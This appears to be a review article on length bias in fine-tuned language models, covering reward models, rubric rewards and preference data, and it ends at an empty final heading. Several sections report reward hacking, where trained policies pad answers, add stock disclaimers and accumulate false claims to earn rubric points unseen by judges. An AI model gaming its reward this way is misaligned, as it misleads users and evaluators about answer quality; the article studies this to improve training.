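# Length as a proxy for informativeness in fine-tuned language models

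## How language models are fine-tuned, and what length and informativeness mean

Before companies offer a language model as an assistant, they fine-tune it, which means training a general text predictor to give useful answers. Much of this training rewards informative answers that cover many points. Such answers tend to be long, so a model can earn more reward either by giving more information or just by writing more. Length bias is the tendency of a rater, an automatic scorer or a training method to favour longer answers more than their content justifies.

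In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) cite reports from as early as 2020 that fine-tuned models write longer answers. They note that earlier researchers had largely dismissed the increase as a side effect of the training algorithm. They also point out that length may be a legitimate training goal, because a longer answer may be more informative. It is hard to say when length stops being evidence of informativeness and becomes a substitute for it.

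### From text predictor to assistant

Before fine-tuning, a language model only continues text, one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Given the prompt "How can I improve my sleep quality?", it might well continue with similar questions instead of answering. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) illustrates this with a question about the capital of France. In supervised fine-tuning, developers teach the model to answer by collecting questions with good answers and training it to predict those answers token by token. The recipe OpenAI published for InstructGPT in 2022 used about 10,000 such examples.

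Imitation teaches the model what an answer looks like, but not which of two decent answers is better. Lambert prints two replies to the sleep question. One is a single sentence recommending a regular bedtime, less caffeine and a quiet, dark bedroom. The other has headings, a numbered list for tonight, a bulleted list for every day, a one-line rule and a suggestion to see a clinician if the trouble lasts. Most people would struggle to define a good answer but can usually pick the one they prefer. Developers therefore collect preference pairs, each consisting of two answers to the same prompt, with one marked as chosen and the other as rejected.

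From many such pairs they train a reward model, which takes a prompt *x* and an answer *y* and returns a single number *r*(*x*, *y*). The usual link between those numbers and people's choices is the Bradley–Terry formula, which gives the probability that a rater prefers answer *y*₁ to answer *y*₂:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

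Two answers with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being preferred. A one-point lead raises the higher-scoring answer's chance to about 73%, and a two-point lead raises it to about 88%. Training adjusts the reward model to minimize the average of −log σ(*r*(chosen) − *r*(rejected)), which raises the scores of chosen answers relative to those of rejected ones.

The formula uses only the difference in scores, and the data don't record why the rater chose one answer over the other. If raters pick the structured sleep answer over the single sentence, the reward model can fit that choice by rewarding the extra advice, the layout or the word count. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) state formally in *Reward Bias Substitution* that many different reward functions explain the same preference data, so a feature unrelated to quality can look identical to one that reflects it.

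Reinforcement learning comes next. The model in training, which the literature calls the policy and writes as π, produces answers to a set of prompts. The reward model scores them, and an algorithm changes the policy so that high-scoring answers become more likely. The standard objective is

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big)$$

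where the second term, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the policy has drifted from its starting point π_ref, and β sets how heavily drift counts against it. A popular shortcut, direct preference optimization (DPO), trains the policy on the preference pairs themselves and skips the separate reward model. Developers in 2026 run more stages than InstructGPT had, and some merge several specialist models into one at the end, but supervised examples and reinforcement learning still do much of the work.

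Human raters are slow and expensive, so developers often replace them with a judge, a language model that grades an answer or picks the better of two. Lambert reprints a well-known judge prompt from the chat evaluation MT-Bench. The prompt includes an instruction not to let length influence the verdict. A judge can also work from a rubric, a list of weighted criteria for a particular prompt. A rubric for the sleep question might give five points for recommending a fixed wake time, three for an afternoon limit on caffeine and one for saying when to see a doctor, and take off two for suggesting alcohol before bed. Developers now use such scores directly as training rewards.

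### Measuring length and informativeness

Informativeness is the amount of correct, non-redundant content in an answer that is relevant to the question. Longer answers are usually more informative, but a long answer can easily be less informative than a short one. For example, one reply to the sleep question is: "Get up at the same time every day, have no caffeine after lunch, and keep the bedroom dark, cool and quiet." Another is: "Sleep is very important, and many people struggle with it. The good news is that there are things you can do. One thing that helps many people is a regular schedule, because going to bed and getting up at regular times keeps your schedule regular." The first reply gives at least three pieces of advice in 21 words, while the second gives one in 45.

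Lambert compares how two versions of the open model Tülu 3 answer a question about reinforcement learning. One version had only supervised fine-tuning, and the other also had preference training. Lambert judges that the answers contain similar information and that the preference-trained one mainly adds structure, formatting and length. That is broadly fair, though the longer answer does include a few items that the shorter one lacks, such as inverse reinforcement learning. Whether those items are informative depends on what the person asking wanted to know.

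*Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* (Hu, Song and colleagues, 2024) splits the quality of an answer into desirability and information mass. Desirability covers qualities such as correctness, consistency and toxicity, and does not depend on length. Information mass, which is closely related to informativeness, is the amount of information in the answer. The paper estimates it with conditional entropy, a measure of how unpredictable the text is given the question. Informativeness as defined above requires some of both, since a wrong or irrelevant statement can be highly unpredictable and still give the reader no useful information.

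Researchers measure length in different units. Singhal and colleagues use tokens, *JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses words, and *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) uses characters. The short sleep answer above has 21 words and 107 characters, and its token count depends on the model's tokenizer. Within one language, the three counts mostly rise and fall together, but formatting such as asterisks and line breaks can add characters and tokens without adding words.

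The length of an answer is also separate from the length of the reasoning behind it. Many current models first write out their working, which markers separate from the final reply, and the product may hide this working from the user. Long reasoning raises questions about computation and accuracy. In *Think Right* (2025), for example, favouring shorter attempts during training sharply reduced both length and accuracy, so the final method gives its length reward only to attempts that reach the right answer. Readers can mistake length for thoroughness only in text they see, so length as a proxy for informativeness concerns the displayed answer.

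### Three ways for ratings to rise with length

A correlation between a feature and a target is spurious when it holds in the training data but fails once someone changes the feature on its own. *Informativeness and Invariance* (2022) describes such features as "useful in the training data but unreliable in general", and connects the causal version of the idea to work by Simon in 1954. In *Beyond Reward Hacking*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) require a reward model to be counterfactually invariant to length, which means that *r*(*T*(*z*)) = *r*(*T*(*z*′)) for every pair of lengths *z* and *z*′, where *T*(*z*) is the prompt and answer as they would have been if the answer's length were *z*. They add that it is very hard to produce the length-50 counterpart of a length-100 answer. Lengthening an answer is easier because anyone can add words without adding content, whereas cutting a dense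 answer in half usually removes content.

When ratings rise with length in a body of data, three different things may be going on, often in some mixture.

Extra content may cause the extra length. *Generating Clinical Vignettes that Preserve Cognitive Formulations* (2026), which studies model-written descriptions of psychiatric cases, gives an example. If the specification for a case requires a sense of current threat, the model describes the threat more richly, which makes the text both longer and more vivid. Trimming the text would also remove the threat. After statistical control for word count, 92% and 94% of the specification's effect on two of the rated items remained. Where ratings work like this, padding an answer should leave its score unchanged, or lower it slightly because the reader has to get through filler.

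A careful writer may produce text that is both longer and better. Someone who knows a lot about insomnia will check the advice and think of exceptions, and will probably write more too. Yang and colleagues created a similar situation when they prompted Claude Opus 4.6 to write legal work at three levels of quality for practising lawyers to compare. The prompts for better work also produced longer work on average in all 30 tasks. Always picking the longer text would have identified the intended winner in 99.3% of the comparisons. Padding a text doesn't make its writer more careful, so a rater who assesses the work itself should again give no extra credit for the padding.

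Alternatively, length itself may sway the rater. Wang and colleagues draw this as an arrow from length directly to the preference label, bypassing the true reward. In this case, padding an answer raises its score without improving it.

Padding an answer is therefore a good way to test whether raters favor length itself, but it cannot show whether they reward content or the writer's care. Testing that requires removing material. If raters reward content, the short sleep answer should score much lower after two of its three tips are removed, but if they reward the writer's reliability, it should still score fairly well with the one sound tip that remains.

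Care and bias also overlap. A hurried rater who has noticed that careful people write long answers may reasonably treat length as a sign of care, and will then score padded answers higher too. The inference is sound only while answers aren't padded, so it fails once a model is trained to maximize the score.

Hu and colleagues tested a crude form of padding with GPT-4 as the judge. They repeated the same answer three times, which tripled its length without adding information. Its win rate against the original fell below 50%, so GPT-4 was not judging by length alone. But repetition is easier to spot than fluent filler. *Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition* (2026) uses a more demanding test, in which a language model rewrites an answer to be much longer while keeping its facts, stance and topic.

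### Why length cannot simply be ignored

A correlation alone rarely shows which mechanism produced it. *The Granularity Gap* (2026), an audit of flattery in Google's Gemini models, found that longer responses received higher flattery scores, with a correlation of 0.18 across 1,200 responses and 0.55 within one category of prompts. The judges may have rewarded length itself, or the longer responses may have contained more flattery, since praise takes words. The audit could not distinguish between these explanations. In another category the correlation was −0.16 because the most flattering responses were short and effusive, a pattern that a judge responding to length alone would not have produced.

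Experiments only partly separate the effect of length from that of informativeness. Yang and colleagues asked 12 of their lawyers to make 300 judgments on pairs the same lawyers had already compared. The researchers kept the better answer in each pair and replaced the weaker one with a new version that was longer than the better one. The share of judgments favouring the better answer fell from 70.3% to 43.7%. If the change reversed the effect of length and altered nothing else, length accounts for about two-thirds of the better answer's original advantage over a coin toss. Yang and colleagues rightly do not describe this effect as bias, because the longer versions may contain more useful analysis.

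A correction that removes all influence of length can therefore remove signal as well. Suppose that every good tip on sleep takes exactly 20 words, no answer contains filler, and the reward is the number of good tips. Length then predicts the reward perfectly. Fitting the best straight line from length to reward and subtracting it leaves every answer with a score of zero, whether it had one tip or five. Real data are never this extreme, but the correction errs in the same direction. Lamparth and colleagues call the resulting loss of true quality overcorrection. In their causal account, length contributes to quality directly, through comprehensiveness, but is also correlated with hedging, flattery and wordiness, so no single adjustment to length can separate its contribution to quality from its association with these flaws.

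*Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (2022) distinguishes two kinds of spurious features. Some are irrelevant to the prediction, such as the director's name when the task is to tell whether a film review is positive. Others are necessary for the right prediction but not sufficient for it, and removing them from a model's internal representation significantly hurts its performance. Length looks more like the second kind, since a response needs more than four words to give six pieces of advice but can run to two hundred words without giving any.

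Even zero correlation between reward and length may be the wrong goal. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025), which proposes a way to remove length bias, acknowledges this in its limitations, because people often prefer detailed answers and some users explicitly ask for long ones. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) aim only for length to have no effect on reward when correctness is fixed, so that wordiness alone never leads a reward model to prefer a wrong answer. This works well for their school mathematics problems, where correct solutions can average 171 words or, when deliberately lengthened, 477. The sleep question has no single correct answer to hold fixed, so someone must first decide which content the person asking needed.

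## Rewards that count the parts of an answer

A rubric lists in advance the content that the person asking needs, and the reward is usually the weighted share of these criteria that an answer satisfies. Length isn't part of this calculation, but the reward still encourages longer answers because each extra sentence is another chance to meet a criterion.

### What an extra sentence earns

Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, write the standard reward for an answer *y* to a prompt *x* as

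$$r(x,y) = \frac{w_1 s_1 + w_2 s_2 + \dots + w_K s_K}{w_1 + w_2 + \dots + w_K}$$

where *K* is the number of criteria, *w*ₖ is the weight of criterion *k*, and *s*ₖ is 1 if the judge finds that the answer meets the criterion and 0 if not. This share is the answer's coverage, or rubric recall. Shan and Shao (2026), in *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, give a more general form in which *s*ₖ can be any score for the criterion. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, also allow negative weights for criteria that describe faults. An answer earns the absolute value of such a weight by avoiding the fault, and the denominator adds up the absolute values of all the weights.

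The rubric for the sleep question has 11 points, including two for not suggesting alcohol. The 21-word reply misses only the point for saying when to see a doctor, so its reward is 10/11, or 0.91. The rambling 45-word reply earns 7 points, for the regular schedule and for leaving out alcohol, so its reward is 0.64. The shorter, more informative answer correctly gets the higher reward.

In the experiments of Mahmoud and colleagues, however, the policy never sees the rubric while it trains, so it has to guess which points will count. Suppose an answer has not yet met a criterion of weight *w*, and an extra sentence would meet it with probability *p*. If the weights add up to *W*, the sentence raises the expected reward by *pw*/*W*. The sentence may also do harm. With probability *q* it breaks a criterion of weight *v* that the answer currently satisfies, such as a ban on false claims. The expected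 change is then

$$\Delta r = \frac{pw - qv}{W}$$

and the sentence is worth adding whenever *pw* exceeds *qv*. If no criterion forbids padding, digression or error, the second term disappears and any chance of a point justifies the sentence. Say a rubric has 20 criteria of weight 3, and the model can aim one sentence at each with a one-in-ten chance of success. A single sentence adds only 0.005 to the expected reward. All 20 together add 0.1, although about 18 of them will earn nothing.

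Such small gains can still steer training. Most of the rubric experiments below use group relative policy optimization (GRPO), an algorithm that samples several answers to the same prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average. It measures each answer's distance from that average in standard deviations, so one extra lucky point counts for a lot when the answers score almost alike. The incentive to grow longer ends once an answer meets every criterion, because its score can't rise any further. Repeating a point neither raises nor lowers the score.

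### An example with ten criteria

Suppose someone writes: "I wake up gasping, and my partner says I stop breathing at night. How can I sleep better?" The most important advice is to get tested for sleep apnea. A short answer might be: "This sounds like sleep apnea, in which the airway keeps closing while you sleep. Ask your doctor for a sleep test. Until then, sleep on your side, skip alcohol in the evening and don't drive when you feel drowsy."

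A long answer gives 600 words of general sleep advice under neat headings but never mentions a test. It also falsely claims that gasping is a sign of deep sleep and that adults need only five hours a night. Each criterion in the rubric is worth one point.

| Criterion | Short answer | Long answer |
|---|---|---|
| Recommends a test for sleep apnea | Yes | No |
| Explains that the airway closes during sleep | Yes | No |
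| Warns against driving while drowsy | Yes | No |
| Advises against alcohol in the evening | Yes | Yes |
| Suggests sleeping on one side | Yes | Yes |
| Recommends a fixed wake time | No | Yes |
| Sets an afternoon limit on caffeine | No | Yes |
| Recommends a cool, dark bedroom | No | Yes |
| Mentions regular exercise | No | Yes |
| Uses headings or bullet points | No | Yes |
| **Reward** | **0.5** | **0.7** |

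The obvious fix is to give the decisive criterion more weight, but this only corrects the ranking of these two answers. If that criterion is worth *w* points and the others stay at one, the short answer earns 4 + *w* points and the long one 7, so the short answer wins once *w* exceeds 3. At *w* = 4, the short answer scores 8 out of 13, and it could still reach 13 by adding everything in the long answer, including its false claims. The heavier weight makes a model less likely to leave out the sleep test, but it doesn't discourage the model from writing the other 600 words.

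Adding a criterion against false claims helps more, if it carries enough weight. When the criterion is worth one point, the long answer still leads 7 to 6, but when it is worth three, the long answer loses 7 to 8. Because the criterion is pass or fail, though, any false claims after the first don't lower the score further.

### What happened to answers in training

Mahmoud and colleagues at the data company Scale AI published a detailed test of this incentive in May 2026. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, on 12,519 medical prompts and, in separate runs, on 19,806 science prompts. The rubrics came from RubricHub, a large collection generated by language models. For each subject, they trained the model once with a weak judge and once with a stronger one. They capped answers at 2,000 tokens and set the KL penalty weight at 0.01, which left answers plenty of room to grow.

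The study used a language model to sort 12,956 rubric criteria from 500 prompts by what they reward. Presence-based criteria give credit when an answer contains something, such as a fact, a list of symptoms or a disclaimer. Absence-based criteria give credit when it avoids an error or an unwanted property. The distinction doesn't depend on the sign of the weight, since all the weights in this collection are positive, and "contains no medically incorrect statements" earns points like any other item.

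Presence-based criteria held 90.2% of the weight and absence-based ones 8.6%, with the rest unclassified. Mahmoud and colleagues offer a sensible explanation: a rubric writer can list the facts an answer should include, but can hardly list all the ways it might mislead or ramble. Under the formula, most faulty sentences therefore break no criterion.

The table shows the weighted share of criteria that the model's answers met before and after training in the medical run with the stronger judge.

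| What the criterion checks | Share of rubric weight | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mentions a topic | 3.3% | 35.0% | 58.4% |
| Lists several items | 17.9% | 28.0% | 46.1% |
| States a specific fact | 49.4% | 21.1% | 33.7% |
| Includes a safety disclaimer | 8.4% | 25.6% | 60.4% |
| Follows a style or layout | 11.3% | 54.2% | 59.9% |
| **All presence-based** | **90.2%** | **27.6%** | **42.5%** |
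| Contains no errors | 3.6% | 36.2% | 39.1% |
| Respects a specific prohibition | 5.0% | 59.4% | 53.0% |
| **All absence-based** | **8.6%** | **51.6%** | **49.6%** |

Disclaimers improved most, as one would expect if the model learned to add whatever was easiest, since almost any medical answer can end with advice to see a doctor. Specific facts carry half the weight but improved less than topics or lists. To meet those criteria, the model must know the fact and guess that the rubric includes it. The row for errors shows that the reward did little to discourage false statements. Before training, the model already failed nearly two-thirds of the error criteria by weight, and in those cases another false statement would not lower its score further.

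Over the same run, the average answer grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters. Presence-based satisfaction rose by about half, so the added text had some content, but satisfaction per character fell by about 44% because length nearly tripled. Some fall is natural even for a careful writer, who makes the most important points first and has only harder or less likely ones left.

### Judge error and incomplete rubrics

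When a rubric reward rises but answers get worse, the judge may be giving points that the answers don't deserve, or the rubric may leave out things that matter. Mahmoud and colleagues designed their study to distinguish these two causes.

Judge error directly affects the incentive to write more, because *p* is the probability that the judge awards the point, whether or not the answer deserves it. This error was measured by checking the training judge against a panel of three stronger models, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. On answers from the untrained model, the weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, agreed with the panel's majority on 82.9% of medical criteria and 75.8% of science criteria. The stronger judge, GPT-OSS-120B, agreed on about 92% of both.

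The researchers then tracked the criteria that the training judge had just begun to credit. When GPT-4o-mini was the training judge, the share of these criteria that all three panel members rejected rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With GPT-OSS-120B, the share showed no upward trend, staying between 15% and 21% in medicine and between 19% and 28% in science. Typical errors included giving full credit for half of a two-part requirement and giving credit for mentioning the right topic without making the required claim. Both errors make it easier to earn points with loosely relevant sentences.

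Answers also grew more under the weak judge. In medicine they reached 4.1 times their original length, compared with 2.8 times under the stronger judge. In science they reached 2.4 times, compared with 1.6. A stronger judge thus seems to prevent some of the growth, but much of it remains. The size of the difference is uncertain because each combination was run only once.

Yang, Guo and colleagues found a similar split with a newer model, Qwen3-8B. They trained it on medical rubrics with GPT-4o-mini as the judge, then tested it on the harder part of HealthBench, OpenAI's collection of medical conversations with physician-written criteria. GPT-4o-mini's scores rose to 72%. Claude Sonnet 4.6's scores for the same answers, using the same criteria, peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined. A fixed difference in strictness would not explain the decline, because Claude's scores would then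 have kept rising with GPT-4o-mini's.

Mahmoud and colleagues looked for what the rubrics missed by having their panel compare the trained model with the original, both with the rubric and without it. In the medical run with the stronger judge, the panel preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when it had the rubric, but preferred the original on 78.4% when it did not. The same three models made both comparisons, so the training judge's leniency cannot explain the reversal.

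The panel rated answers without the rubric on a scale from 1 to 7. After training, completeness rose from 4.56 to 5.63, as the reward was designed to achieve, but factual correctness fell from 4.85 to 4.00, conciseness from 5.71 to 2.80, and overall quality from 4.91 to 3.89.

How much worse the trained model scores depends partly on the panel's instructions. They tell the judges to score an answer that lists many items and gets several wrong below a shorter, fully accurate one, and the trained model's answers come close to the first description. The correctness scale also counts errors without considering how many statements the answer makes. One or two wrong claims merit a 5 and three or four merit a 3, so a longer answer with the same proportion of errors would score lower.

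The model may have received a lower rating for correctness because its answers made more claims, so the rating doesn't show that individual claims became less reliable. When Mahmoud and colleagues compared answers to the same prompt at different stages of training, the number of false claims rose with presence-based satisfaction (a correlation of 0.20), but the proportion of false claims did not (−0.01). Counting errors is still a reasonable way to grade medical advice, because a patient who reads three false statements is worse off than one who reads one.

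The pattern was milder when the same trained model answered prompts from HealthBench. Answers grew from 2,067 to 3,444 characters, and the panel's overall rating without a rubric fell from 4.64 to 4.41. Mahmoud and colleagues find the weaker effects consistent with HealthBench's more balanced criteria, of which 22.5% by weight are absence-based. This balance may explain the weaker correlations with HealthBench's own criteria, but it doesn't explain the smaller changes in length and ratings, because the model was trained on RubricHub's criteria and the panel rated answers without a rubric. Those smaller changes are more likely due to the two sets of prompts calling for different answers.

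### From correlation to cause

Mahmoud and colleagues say that their evidence linking presence-based criteria to length is correlational. Across eight stages of training, after subtracting each prompt's own average, length had a correlation of 0.53 with presence-based satisfaction and zero with absence-based satisfaction. Subtracting the averages removes differences between easy and hard prompts but not trends over time. Length and presence-based satisfaction both rose during training, so they would correlate even if neither affected the other. Mahmoud and colleagues suggest changing the weights or adding negative criteria as the next experiments.

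Editing finished answers gives more direct evidence about the reward. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) did this with medical answers and found that naming one more item raised the reward by 7.3 points, while deleting the key advice lowered it by only 0.9. The paper attributes this more to adding up separate criteria than to length.

Evidence about training itself predates the widespread use of rubric rewards. In *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training*, Wu, Hu and colleagues (2023) trained a small model, T5-large, to answer ambiguous factual questions from supplied passages, using three rewards instead of the usual one. A completeness reward covered the whole answer and was based on comparisons of which answer left out less information. A factual reward applied to each sentence. A relevance reward applied to each clause, adding a point if the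 clause was fine and subtracting one if it was irrelevant, repetitive or incoherent.

When Wu and colleagues removed the relevance reward and kept the other two, answers became 76% longer. The completeness score rose from 0.27 to 0.74, while the share of clauses that passed the relevance check fell from 52% to 25%. The model had started copying large parts of the passages. Because they changed the reward and retrained, this is causal evidence that rewarding completeness produces long answers when nothing penalizes irrelevance. Unlike the standard rubric sum, the relevance reward penalized irrelevant clauses, so adding a clause raised the expected relevance reward only if the clause was more likely than not to pass.

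They could also set the length by changing the weight of the relevance reward. Cutting it from 0.4 to 0.2 made answers 46% longer. The longer answers were more complete and more accurate, with 86% of sentences passing the factual check, compared with 76% for the shortest answers. This model drew on reliable passages, so more text often meant more support for its claims, whereas the medical model of Mahmoud and colleagues had only its own knowledge. Pressure to be complete can therefore add useful detail or errors, depending on where the added material comes from.

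### Rubric training that shortened answers

Rubric rewards don't always lengthen answers. In *Health-SCORE*, Yang, Janghorbani and colleagues (2026) condensed physicians' criteria from HealthBench into 29 reusable ones. A language model selects the relevant criteria for each prompt, 11.5 on average. An answer gains a point for each desirable criterion it meets and loses a point for each listed fault it contains. The trained model's final answers averaged 364 tokens, compared with 683 before training on this reward. The average was 425 after training on the physicians' original criteria and 601 after training on five fixed, general criteria.

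The most obvious difference from the RubricHub experiments is Health-SCORE's tenth criterion, which says that an answer should not be long, redundant or verbose. At least six others forbid other things, such as inventing clinical information or giving unsafe advice. Under these criteria, an extra sentence can lower an answer's score. They can't fully explain why answers became shorter, however, because answers also became somewhat shorter under the five general criteria, which didn't forbid verbosity.

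A similar ban had little effect in the setting that Mahmoud and colleagues had used. In *Eat Your Precision*, Ryu, Kim and colleagues (2026) trained the same model on the same medical collection, and answers grew from 2,432 to 9,195 characters. When they added general criteria against padding and error, answers still grew to 8,457 characters. This may be partly because the other criteria diluted the ban. The RubricHub prompts that Mahmoud and colleagues sampled had 26 criteria each on average, so a single ban would carry about 4% of the total weight if all weights were equal. Among Health-SCORE's 11.5 selected criteria, it carries about 9%.

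Health-SCORE also puts the judge's criteria in the policy's prompt during training, which changes *p*. The model can then write the sentences that will earn points, and has no reason to add others in case they score. Mahmoud and colleagues found that an untrained model's answers earned a reward of 0.75 from the panel with the medical rubric in the prompt, against 0.25 without it. Training with the weak judge and a hidden rubric never raised the model's reward above 0.38. So the model could already write most of what the rubrics required, and mainly lacked information about which points to make. When that information is unavailable, making more points is a reasonable substitute.

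The task mattered too. Yang, Janghorbani and colleagues trained a model on health-data tasks, which include writing clinical notes from information in the prompt. One prompt describes a child's ear infection and asks for a standard note. The untrained model added examination findings that weren't in the prompt, while the trained model used only the facts supplied. Most additions in a task like this are mistakes, whereas an answer to a general health question could almost always include one more relevant remark.

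Health-SCORE also used much less compute, with about 30 GPU-hours for all training and evaluation, while each main run by Mahmoud and colleagues used 16 faster GPUs for about a day and a half. A policy trained for less time has fewer chances to learn what the judge will accept. Health-SCORE also warns that a model can exploit a rubric with stock phrases or needless disclaimers while keeping its answers short.

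Because all these differences occurred together, the comparison cannot show which mattered most. *Autorubric* (2026) reports training on roughly 320 instruction-following prompts, each with about seven expert-curated criteria, and testing on another 81. Average length on the validation prompts fell by 33%, from 1,097 to 733 tokens, while the number of answers with a perfect score rose from 21 to 30 out of 81. In instruction-following tasks, the prompt contains much of what the judge will check, and these rubrics were short, as Health-SCORE's were. Both studies are small, but they suggest that answers grow when the reward depends on a long list of criteria missing from the prompt, and that they may shrink when the list is short and the prompt includes it.

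## How preference data teach a reward model to favour length

A preference pair records which of two answers a rater chose but, unlike a rubric, doesn't state the criteria. A reward model therefore has to learn the raters' standards from thousands of choices. If the chosen answers are usually longer, the model can fit many of those choices by rewarding length.

### How much longer the chosen answers are

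Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *From Lists to Emojis*, counted the words in preferred and rejected answers in four large datasets. Preferred answers were longer on average in all of them.

| Dataset | Who chose | Words in preferred answers | Words in rejected answers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLHFlow-Preference | Mixture | 167 | 140 | 19% |
| LMSYS-Arena | People | 192 | 160 | 20% |
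| AlpacaEval | GPT-4 | 325 | 239 | 36% |
| UltraFeedback | GPT-4 | 198 | 175 | 13% |

The length gap between preferred and rejected answers depends on more than the rater. GPT-4 chose the preferred answers in both AlpacaEval and UltraFeedback, yet the gap is nearly three times as large in AlpacaEval. The AlpacaEval benchmark compares each model's answers with a fixed set from GPT-4. Those GPT-4 answers are long, averaging 364 words by Hu and colleagues' count, and many of the 258 models in the data were probably weaker than GPT-4. Whenever the GPT-4 answer wins, it raises the average length of preferred answers, even if it won for reasons other than length.

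For UltraFeedback, GPT-4 instead scored each answer on instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness, and the answer with the higher average score became the preferred one. Zhang and colleagues suggest that format and length affect the judgement less when the criteria are this specific. That is plausible, though the two datasets also contain different answers.

Hu and colleagues examined 14 widely used preference datasets and found that chosen answers were generally longer. They describe this as a length bias in human labelling, but GPT-4 labelled UltraFeedback, for example, and a reward model labelled another of the datasets. In the version of Anthropic's dialogue data that they used, GPT-4 had written replacements for the preferred answers, so the length of those answers reflects GPT-4's writing style more than raters' preferences. The datasets also overlap. Two are cleaned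 versions of UltraFeedback, and a collection of 700,000 pairs draws on at least three of the others.

Chosen answers are sometimes only slightly longer than rejected ones. In the data that *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) analyses, they were longer by 2.87 words and 16 characters on average, and length alone could not reliably separate the two groups.

Reward models learn from pairs of answers, so how often the longer answer wins matters more than the averages. In *PARIKSHA* (2024), a study of people and language models as raters in many languages, the model raters chose the longer answer about 60% of the time when it was 40 to 100 words longer, and people chose it slightly more often. The preference weakened once the difference passed 100 words, possibly because very long answers in some languages contained gibberish. Zhang and colleagues, by contrast, found that GPT-4 usually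 preferred length and formatting more strongly than people did. It is therefore unclear whether replacing human raters with a model strengthens or weakens the preference for length, and the effect may well differ by language and task.

In the clinical comparisons in *Preferred, Not Safer* (2026), preferred answers were also systematically longer, but preference was negatively associated with scores on the safety-critical parts of a rubric. None of the earlier figures shows that the longer answers were worse, and these comparisons come closer to showing it. A reward model trained on such choices could learn to value length even though the preferred answers were, if anything, less safe. The comparisons don't show that length caused the choices, however.

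### What raters may see in a longer answer

Hu and colleagues argue that length affects a judge's preference mainly because longer answers contain more information. For an answer *z* to an instruction *x*, as seen by a rater *e*, they write their split of quality into desirability (*D*) and information mass (*H*) as

$$Q_e(z \mid x) = f\big(D_e(z \mid x),\, H_e(z \mid x)\big)$$

Here *D* is the probability that the rater finds the answer acceptable. The paper doesn't specify *f*, so we can't work out from the formula how much extra information would make up for an error.

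To estimate information mass, they turn the instruction and the answer into embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent meaning, and compute

$$H(Z \mid X) = H(X,Z) - H(X), \qquad H = -\operatorname{tr}(\Sigma \log \Sigma)$$

where Σ is a scaled covariance matrix of the embeddings. The entropy is low when the embeddings vary in only a few directions and high when they vary in many. It is thus a measure of variety.

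In one experiment, GPT-4 was asked for biased, inconsistent, illogical or toxic answers with nearly the same information mass as its ordinary ones. GPT-4 also judged the answers, and it preferred the ordinary ones well over half the time. In another experiment, it was asked for concise or detailed answers, with no restriction on desirability. On the AlpacaEval prompts, the concise answers averaged 112 words, the ordinary ones 373 and the detailed ones 488. The concise answers beat the ordinary ones only 16% of the time, while the detailed ones beat them 66% of the time. Twenty-five people from the technology industry gave similar verdicts, with win rates of 11% for the concise answers and 62% for the detailed ones.

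They also had GPT-4 write answers within five ranges of length and compared each set with the standard reference answers.

| Requested length in words | Average length in words | Information mass | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–200 | 146 | 0.506 | 20.7% |
| 200–400 | 355 | 0.576 | 47.3% |
| 400–600 | 541 | 0.605 | 62.6% |
| 600–800 | 708 | 0.622 | 71.2% |
| 800–1,000 | 913 | 0.635 | 67.0% |

The first 200 or so extra words add 0.07 to information mass, while the last 200 add only 0.01. The win rate falls at the end, even though information mass is still rising. Hu and colleagues attribute the fall to lower desirability, because very long answers can become less consistent.

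These results fit their account, but they would also fit a judge that prefers longer answers, up to about 700 words, regardless of how much information they contain. Word count and information mass rise together in every row of the table. In the desirability experiment, the researchers kept answers to similar lengths to match their information mass, so neither quantity varied much. Only the answer repeated three times separated the two, and that kind of padding is easy to spot. Information probably explains much of the preference, but the experiments can't show how much.

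Readers can also trust longer answers more, even when the extra length doesn't help them judge those answers. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, showed 179 people a model's answers to multiple-choice or trivia questions and asked how likely each answer was to be correct. Some answers came with a long explanation (a median of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model), and others came with a short one (24 to 34 words) or only a phrase such as "I am not sure". The researchers fixed each answer before generating the explanations, so a longer explanation could not make the answer more accurate.

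People were more confident in answers with longer explanations. The Bayes factor, which measures how much better the data fit a difference than no difference, was 25 for long versus short explanations and over 100 for short explanations versus none. But the extra text didn't help people tell right answers from wrong ones. Given a random correct answer and a random incorrect one, a participant would rate the correct one higher about 54% of the time with long explanations and 57% with none (guessing would give 50%). The Bayes factor for that comparison was 0.23, which is moderate evidence of no difference.

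The long explanations also contained more reasoning, so the study didn't test the effect of length alone. Participants rated one answer at a time instead of choosing between two, and most knew little about the subjects. On the multiple-choice questions, they went along with the model 82% of the time. When they overruled it, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of the same questions. An expert might have made better use of the extra reasoning, but a rater comparing two answers on an unfamiliar subject is in much the same position as these participants.

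*compar:IA* (2026), which describes the French government's website for comparing chatbots, warns that some users may vote without reading both answers carefully and may go by length, tone or formatting. It doesn't measure how often this happens. Collecting more votes would average out individual carelessness but not a habit that most voters share. Yang and colleagues similarly note in their study of legal work that raters can agree closely because they all rely on the same surface cues.

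### Why fair raters are not enough

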